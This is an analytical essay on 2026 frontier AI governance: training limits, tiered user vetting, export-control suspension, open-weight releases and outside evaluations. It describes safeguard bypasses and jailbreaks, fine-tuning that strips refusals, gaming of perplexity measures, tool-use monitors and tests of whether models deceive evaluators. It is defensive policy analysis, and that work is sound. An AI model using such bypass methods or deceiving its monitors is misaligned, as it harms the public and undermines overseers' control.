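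OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a different proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text after pretraining, and a lower score is better. Developers would not go past the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

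A single limit would be hard to apply across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two equally good models each had a total loss of 1.5 on a word, the one that split it into two tokens would average a loss of 0.75 per token, and the one that split it into three would average 0.5. Each company also measures loss on its own private code.

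A company could also manipulate its model's perplexity score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would worsen its score on ordinary text. They still think a perplexity limit would be useful alongside other measures.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures. He welcomed work on shared measures but pointed out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warns that if companies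 limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

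## Deciding who may use a new model, and under what conditions

A company that goes ahead with a model still has to decide who may use it. As long as it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can give some people more access than others and change their access later. The table lists the main options, from narrowest to widest.

| Who may use the model | What the developer can see | What it can change or withdraw | Example |
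|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Everything the model does, if monitoring covers it | Any use, at once | OpenAI's Astra in August 2026 |
| Selected partners | Their requests, the answers and whatever they report back | Any partner's access | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Vetted users | Requests and answers, tied to an identity it has checked | Safeguards for a group of users, or one user's access | OpenAI's Daybreak programme |
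| The public, with safeguards | Requests and answers, often without knowing who is behind them | Filters for everyone, or one account | Claude Fable 5, and Astra from September 2026 |
| The public, with few limits | The same, but with fewer automated checks | Rules and accounts, usually after misuse has begun | Older, weaker models |

The second column applies only if the developer keeps records. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their requests or the answers. The developer can still block a request as it arrives, but it can't search past requests for patterns later.

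A developer also can't take back what users have already obtained. If someone has used a model to write a working attack on a hospital's software, they will still have it after the developer closes their account.

Another option is to give people the model's results without access to the model. Since August, Anthropic's Enterprise customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the product is meant only for code the customer owns. This restriction is hard to enforce for open-source code, which anyone can copy.

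### From staged release to tiers of users

In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI couldn't withdraw any of these versions once it had published their weights. In 2020, it kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access to the model instead. In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published recommended practices for companies deploying language models. They advised developers to ban harmful uses such as fraud and to enforce the ban with content filters, limits on the number of requests, monitoring, and approval of customers' applications before launch.

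Developers still use most of those measures. The biggest change is that they now vary a model's safeguards depending on who the user is and what work they do. In 2019, OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with selected partners before releasing them publicly. In 2026, a penetration tester, who attacks systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses, can get help from a model that refuses the same request from someone the developer doesn't know.

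### Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before a general release.

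*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* questioned the announcement, comparing it to OpenAI's publicity for GPT-2, in which safety fears also drew attention to the product. But this time there was independent evidence of the danger. AISI tested Mythos Preview and judged that the attacks it carried out would take human professionals days.

Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at its launch: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to cover this use.

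On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It mainly chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements before they got access.

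By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic, people could not check, report and fix flaws as quickly as the model found them. This is a good argument for giving defenders a head start, but a head start of a few months could end before they have fixed much of what they found.

### The general release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing partners could switch to Mythos 5, which is the same model without the cyber safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When they detect one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

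Classifiers divert requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But the diversions are concentrated in a few professions. If 4% of all sessions were about security or biology, the classifiers could divert every one and still stay under 5%. At launch, Anthropic did choose to divert most requests in biology and chemistry. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Fortune (2026) that some harmless requests might be blocked at first.

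Anthropic justified the wider release mainly by the strength of its safeguards. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside testing organisations had not found one that worked for long tasks either, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. A thousand hours is only about six months of full-time work for one person, and a popular model will attract far more effort than that. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It stores all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to help with detection.

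A week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards that a general release would need. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic may have meant safeguards that were precise as well as strong, since Fable 5's safeguards were strong partly because they blocked a lot of harmless work. Holding the model back could gain only limited time, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without such safeguards.

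### The 19-day suspension

Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then, the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, but Glasswing's other partners had to wait longer.

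According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had only reached the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding work.

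The episode is strong evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its users very quickly. But customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days because of a bypass that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

### The release of OpenAI's Astra models

Most of OpenAI's delay in releasing Astra was in August, while it strengthened the model's safeguards and before anyone outside the company could use it in their work. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get access "in the coming days". Even this short wait frustrated users, and Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

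Members of the public get Astra with OpenAI's standard safeguards. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers add protection beyond the model's own training. If OpenAI considers an account high-risk, Astra refuses a wider range of security work.

OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, in case the model itself does something unauthorised. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the next action before the model continues. If the task came from a developer's own software, the task stops instead. OpenAI warned that the monitoring could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security.

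OpenAI justified the release by concluding that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, as its Preparedness Framework requires. Outsiders can't check this conclusion without a published risk tolerance. They also know little about the government's role. Brockman told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government, but he declined to describe it.

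OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, whom it did not name in its announcement. It said that access would follow through Blue, the lower of two tiers in its Daybreak programme. Three months later, OpenAI had only partly done this. According to its guide to Daybreak, Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also has approval for Red, the higher tier. Everyone else in Blue gets the same Astra as the public. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version, users need Red itself.

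Defenders therefore had a much shorter head start with Astra than with Mythos Preview, but they needed it less. Glasswing's partners already had Mythos 5, and in August OpenAI had given Daybreak Red users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised security model.

### How companies vet users

Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three levels on 6 October, and moved Glasswing's members to the highest. The details below come from the early December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

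| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

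To verify their identity, individuals must show Anthropic a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, student cards or digital driving licences. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also checks individuals' identity, and requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key, a small device whose secret code can't be copied to another machine.

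**Proof of purpose.** Applicants for Defense Access only have to describe their security work. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as recent credit for discovering a publicly listed flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own testing team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

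These documents are evidence of a team's past work, but they don't establish how it will use the model. A criminal could also break into an approved account. Anthropic therefore requires security measures such as multifactor authentication and, for the two higher tiers, background checks on staff. Applicants attest that they have these measures, so a careless firm could gain access by overstating its security.

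**Logging.** Anthropic requires vetted users to allow data retention so that it can look for misuse. But organisations already exempt from this requirement for Fable or Mythos models can stay exempt for internal work, so some users with access to the most dangerous capabilities leave the fewest records. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data on systems they control while its automated monitoring checks it. Botcrawl reports that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it similarly warned that it might limit access where it couldn't see who was making a request or why.

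A vetted firm may use a model to serve clients who have not been vetted themselves, as when a security firm tests a hospital's network. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service of this kind, and a named company officer must sign off on it. The security firm's staff can run the model and give the hospital a finished report. Since the autumn, firms have also been able to apply to offer defensive products that run the model in the background, provided that customers can't instruct it or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

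OpenAI bans Daybreak users from passing their access on to customers, and directs firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. Companies that resell models might not take on any responsibility. For example, Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* says that the coding platform helps customers apply to Anthropic's programme, but that the agreement is only between the customer and Anthropic.

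**Withdrawal.** Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI removes individuals' access if they switch off the required account security. After finding a technical fault in its own verification process, OpenAI also cut off the affected Daybreak Blue users, apologised and asked them to apply again.

Vetting can't keep out every unauthorised user. At least a few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos, according to an article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. The risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Once the developer notices an intruder, though, it can end their access by closing the account, which wouldn't stop someone who had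 stolen the weights.

### Large firms, small defenders and the power to choose

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios also pointed out that selective access benefits the AI companies commercially, because they can sell their most powerful models while keeping dangerous abilities away from most people.

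Anthropic's best defence of starting with large firms is that many people rely on their software. When Google fixes a flaw in its browser, a village school that uses the browser is safer too. This argument is much weaker for firms that sell security products. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview from the first day, while smaller competitors could not. Customers of those competitors gain nothing from a better CrowdStrike product.

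OpenAI says buying its services doesn't guarantee admission to Daybreak. But one factor it considers is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large company can usually demonstrate this more easily than a town council with one security engineer.

Small defenders had good reason to complain in the spring. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to verify large numbers of defenders with Anthropic's selection of about 40 organisations. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time, at most 0.1% of that number. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders without special access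 were also getting high refusal rates from ordinary models.

Access has improved a lot since then. An independent researcher can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. The price has fallen from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Claude Mythos 5.2. But small organisations still need staff who can fix what the model finds, and Daybreak is not available in every region.

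Biologists have waited longer than security researchers for access to Anthropic's Mythos models. At one stage, Anthropic limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it set up a separate programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants. Vetted life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2.

The objection that private companies shouldn't choose who gets such powerful tools is harder to answer. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. These concerns are reasonable, but they involve judgements about foreign governments that a company has no public mandate to make. Applicants also have little recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply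 after seven days, while OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

Involving a government solves only part of the problem. The US government now helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, so the company no longer decides alone. But a hospital in Brazil has no more say over American officials than over Anthropic, and in June the export controls cut off foreign partners that Anthropic had already vetted. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually be best suited to carry on work like Glasswing, but no such body yet decides who gets access.

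### How far the companies' criteria agree

AI companies have no shared standard for deciding who may use a model with fewer safeguards. But Anthropic and OpenAI have similar requirements, including a verified identity, legitimate security work, permission to test the systems involved and secure accounts. Both reserve their highest access tiers for organisations.

The two companies can still treat the same person differently. An independent researcher who analyses malware can apply to use Mythos 5.2 with reduced safeguards for defensive work, but can't do the same for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, because Daybreak Red isn't open to applications from individuals. In April, OpenAI had been the more open of the two.

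Companies are closer to agreeing on how to judge a jailbreak. After the June suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
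- how easily other people could find or obtain it

The Amazon researchers' technique would presumably have scored low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same. OpenAI said in September that it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system. An agreed scale would help companies and governments decide when a safeguard has failed badly enough to justify restricting a model. They would still need separate criteria for which users can have the safeguards removed.

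## Handing over model weights

Vetting users, monitoring them and closing their accounts are only possible while the developer, or a company working with it, runs the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model without either company. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple desktop computers are enough to run it. A hospital could therefore use it on patient records without sending them anywhere, but the same privacy would be available to criminals.

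The release is also permanent. Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 from every customer in June because customers never had the weights. Meta could delete its own files, but not the copies on other people's machines. If testers find a dangerous ability next year, Meta can publish a safer version, but anyone with the old one can keep using it.

Safeguards don't reliably survive the release of a model's weights. A person who downloads the weights can run the model without its classifiers and remove its refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further). Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently defeat the existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

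### Who takes over the developer's work

After a company publishes a model's weights to everyone, many outsiders may test the model, but none of them has to, so the company's own tests are the last ones sure to happen. Nobody screens requests to the model unless the user chooses to. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can identify. Meta's own licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. In Europe, publishing a frontier model's weights doesn't free the company from its legal duties. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover frontier models.

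A developer that transfers weights to a cloud company to host the model can keep much more control, provided the weights stay secret. The developer still does the main testing and can have the model switched off. But the host's computers now receive users' requests, so the contract has to settle who runs the filters, who keeps records, who investigates suspicious accounts and how quickly the host must act when the developer asks it to. The contract also has to cover security, because the weights could now be stolen from either company. If it is vague, each company may assume that the other is watching for misuse.

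Hosting a model gives a company much less control over who uses it when the weights are already public. Together AI, Groq and several other companies run Muse Spark Open for customers. Any of them can refuse a customer, but that customer can go to another host or download the model.

A licence that lets another developer modify the model raises a different problem, because the original test results may not apply to the modified version. If a drug company trains a general model on chemistry papers, for example, the new version may exceed a threshold for chemical weapons that the original was well below. The company is best placed to test the model again because only it knows exactly what it changed, but it may have no one who knows how. A licensee can also damage safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly wore away one of the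 better safeguards they tested.

A careful licence would require the drug company to repeat the dangerous-capability tests, share the results and keep equivalent filters, and would forbid it from passing on the weights. It could also require the company to delete the weights when the licence ends, but the original developer would struggle to check that no copy remained. Meta has a similar rule for its own models. It presumes that a model with minor changes is as risky as the original and needs at least equivalent safeguards. Such a rule would bind an outside developer only if the developer's licence included it.

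### When a modifier becomes responsible in the EU

The AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", normally the company that developed it. According to the news site PPC Land, a company that builds the model into a product is responsible for the product, while the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market.

A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls this the core test. The European Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb that the company generally becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For example, if the original took 90 days to train on a certain cluster, the modifier would generally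 become a provider after more than 30 days on the same machines. When the computing power used to train the original is unknown, the guidelines use a third of a general threshold instead.

Few companies will qualify. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that, according to the guidelines, few current modifications are expected to reach the one-third threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The high threshold is sensible because a clinic that adapts a model to its own letters shouldn't need a frontier developer's compliance department.

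But computing power is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a model has become. In their longest attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 305 million tokens, compared with the 550 billion used to train it. For a model of the same size, that is about 0.06% of the original computing, some 600 times less than the EU's figure of one third. Most safeguards fail after much less fine-tuning, so someone could strip out a model's refusals without coming near the EU's figure.

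Regulators could still decide that such a person had significantly changed the model's systemic risk if they treat the computing figure as only an indicator, as CMS does. But the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. On that reading, the duties would stay with the original developer, which had no say in the change.

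### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Developers used to judge the risk of an open-weight release largely by how often the model refused dangerous requests. This tests only the model as released, which an attacker can modify. In August 2025, before publishing two open-weight models called gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They produced a version of the model that refused almost nothing and was otherwise about as capable as the original. They then trained the model further in biology, where it could browse the web, and separately in hacking, using 264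 competition puzzles.

On one set of questions about the stages of a biological attack, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about this ability.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had rated below its High threshold. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

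The hacking training made little difference. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through any of the simulated networks. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches, which extra hacking training didn't fix.

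OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The test was much harder than counting refusals, and it is good evidence of what an attacker could have done at the time, but weaker evidence about later years. The training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers gave the model only simple tools. An attacker who keeps the weights can add better tools as they appear.

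The hacking result is also weak evidence about newer models. In 2025, the general weaknesses of AI agents limited what gpt-oss could do. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into a much harder network in every run, so a developer that wanted to publish a comparable model would have to repeat the whole exercise.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer could also try to make a model that has nothing dangerous for an attacker to bring out. OpenAI took a step in this direction with gpt-oss by roughly halving the text it used from several biology-related datasets. The reduction had no substantial effect, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without it.

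O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, went further and tried to remove the relevant text. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, less than 1% of the size of Muse Spark Open. A program searched every training document for a list of terms such as "pathogen". The strictest version of the filter dropped every document that contained two or more of the terms, about 8% of the collection. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents in the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

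They measured the result with questions on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

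The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards could resist. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which someone could rent for perhaps a few hundred dollars at most. OpenAI's imagined attacker had thousands of times as much to spend. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a longer attack would cost little more. They think good data would be the main obstacle, because the dataset they used was part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

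A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a relevant passage. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with supplied passages. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage needs the model less. This is only partly reassuring, because a beginner may need more help understanding a paper than finding it.

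Filtering would probably work less well for hacking. Knowledge of a particular virus comes from a small share of documents, but an attacker uses many of the same skills as any good programmer. A developer could hardly remove those skills from a model built for coding, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

These were small, text-only models that the researchers had not trained to hold conversations. The experiment gives developers a strong reason to filter biology data before training, but it doesn't show that a frontier model trained on filtered data would be safe to publish.

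### What the companies' policies allow

OpenAI and Meta approach open-weight releases in similar ways. The table uses Meta's April 2026 framework, but Meta assessed Muse Spark Open under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which may have changed some of the terms.

| Developer | How it tests a model before publishing weights | What should prevent publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains the model further to bring out dangerous abilities | A High rating without safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
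| Meta | Does the same, and tests safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model | A High or Critical rating without validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI | No framework in METR's December 2025 list | No threshold in a framework on that list |

Read strictly, OpenAI's and Meta's rules nearly ban publishing the weights of any High model. Both require effective safeguards, and no one has shown that safeguards in a frontier model can survive a determined attempt to train them away. Meta's example of an adequate biology safeguard is one that produces safe answers to at least 80% of requests, but this would give little protection once the weights are published if an attacker can cut refusals to almost nothing.

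It therefore matters why Meta considered Muse Spark Open safe. Meta says the model met its framework's thresholds for release and received extra safety training because its weights would be open. If the model's abilities were moderate even after hostile fine-tuning, the decision fits the April rules. If Meta was relying on the extra training, the case for release is much weaker. The announcement doesn't make clear which it was. Meta published detailed results in a model card but said the full evaluation report would come later. A critic who finds a mistake in a late report on a hosted model can still get the model changed, but Meta had already released the weights of this one.

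Meta has changed its mind about openness more than once. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). In April 2026, Muse Spark became Meta's first frontier model without open weights, according to The Decoder. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it wouldn't say whether it would publish that model's weights. Six weeks later it published Muse Spark Open. Outsiders can learn from a framework when Meta should withhold weights, but the framework doesn't oblige Meta to publish a model that passes.

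Outsiders know less about the leading Chinese developers' criteria. METR listed no Chinese company among the twelve with frameworks in December 2025, though some may have published one since. The Chinese companies 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI had promised a framework by signing the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose models OpenAI used as its open-weight comparisons for gpt-oss, had not made that promise. These companies may well test their models carefully, but no framework on METR's list commits them to withholding a dangerous model.

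### Arguments over open weights

Open weights let people study a model without its developer's permission. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek's model because DeepSeek had published the weights. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could look for weaknesses in their filtering. Research on fine-tuning attacks, including research that embarrasses developers, would be much harder if only developers had the weights.

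Local control is also a practical benefit. In June, a government order cut off Fable 5's customers for 19 days. A company running Muse Spark Open on its own machines would have been able to keep working through such a suspension. Local control would protect a criminal from being cut off in the same way.

Zuckerberg's case for sharing weights is mainly about the balance of power, which he calls "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone*. He warns there against a future in which a few institutions control superintelligence. He also argues from competition, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions on foreign open-source models and wanting American ones to be the best in the world. Meta also has a commercial reason to favour openness, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed.

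The argument about power is strongest where defenders can use a model as quickly as attackers. A software company can look for flaws in its own code with the same model that a hacker uses. Even in software, though, Anthropic's partners found flaws faster than people could fix them. Defenders are worse off in biology, because having the same model as a terrorist doesn't give a town a vaccine.

The main argument for caution is that a company can't take model weights back once it has published them, whereas it can still publish them after a delay. But waiting only helps until someone else publishes a similar model. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If that still holds, open models would match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between October 2026 and April 2027. A delay is therefore most useful if defenders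 spend it fixing their systems.

### The test of added risk

Many decisions about open weights depend on marginal risk, which is how much danger a release adds, given what people can already obtain. This reasoning is sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, withholding an equally good one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits.

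OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to High, and whether the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. But on the test of failed laboratory experiments that OpenAI later gave Astra, gpt-oss did significantly better than all three competitors, even before the hostile training. Whether the added risk was small therefore depends on how much weight that test deserves.

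The comparison was also uneven because OpenAI had not retrained its competitors' models. Their worst-case abilities were probably higher than they appeared, which would make gpt-oss's true contribution smaller than the scores suggest. Scores also leave out other differences, such as how easily people can run or fine-tune a model. A model that runs on two desktop computers could add risk even if it is no more capable than one that needs a data centre.

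How risky an open release looks also depends on what it is compared with. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what attackers could already get from closed models through jailbreaks. This makes an open release look less risky, because o3 was more capable than the open model. But OpenAI can fix a jailbreak or close an account, so attackers can rely less on o3 than on a model they have downloaded.

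The test becomes dangerous when companies apply it repeatedly. Suppose a score of 70 on some benchmark would mean real help with a weapon, the best public model scores 50, and every company regards a gain of 4 points as insignificant. One company publishes a model that scores 54. A rival compares its own model with that one and publishes at 58. The fifth release reaches 70, although no company made a gain it regarded as significant. With one release every three months, this would take a year. Each release permanently raises the baseline because no one can recall the weights.

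This can happen even when companies share no policy. All the open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison came from Chinese developers, so companies without a framework on METR's list helped set the baseline for an American release. Gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next company. Wallace and colleagues recognised the danger and warned developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Comparing models with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021, prevents the drift. Meta similarly counts an outcome as new if nobody could achieve it without general-purpose AI. The thresholds in Meta's earlier framework depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, which a model could avoid doing simply by resembling one already public. In the April version, a model reaches the High threshold if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat, whatever else is available.

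These thresholds stop the ratchet only if developers can't excuse a model that crosses them by pointing to its low added risk. Gpt-oss passed both of OpenAI's tests, so the company didn't have to choose between them, but it may have to soon. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues. OpenAI could then invoke the competitor clause in its framework if a rival had already released such a model without comparable safeguards. The clause's condition about overall risk is a test of added risk.

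## Access for outside evaluators, and what their reviews found

Anyone can study an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, but the developer of a closed model decides who may examine it, how closely and for how long. External evaluators include METR, AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the research organisations Apollo Research and Transluce. They test models, look for weaknesses in safeguards and check whether a company's evidence supports its safety claims, though how much they can find out depends largely on what the company lets them see.

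### What each kind of access can answer

| What the evaluator can use | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help? | Whether the model lacks an ability or is only refusing | Bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 |
| A version without safeguards | What could someone do after getting past the safeguards? | How hard it is to get past them | AISI's tests of Mythos 5 |
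| The model's reasoning text | Did the model recognise the test, or plan to deceive? | Anything it didn't write down | METR's tests of four companies' internal models |
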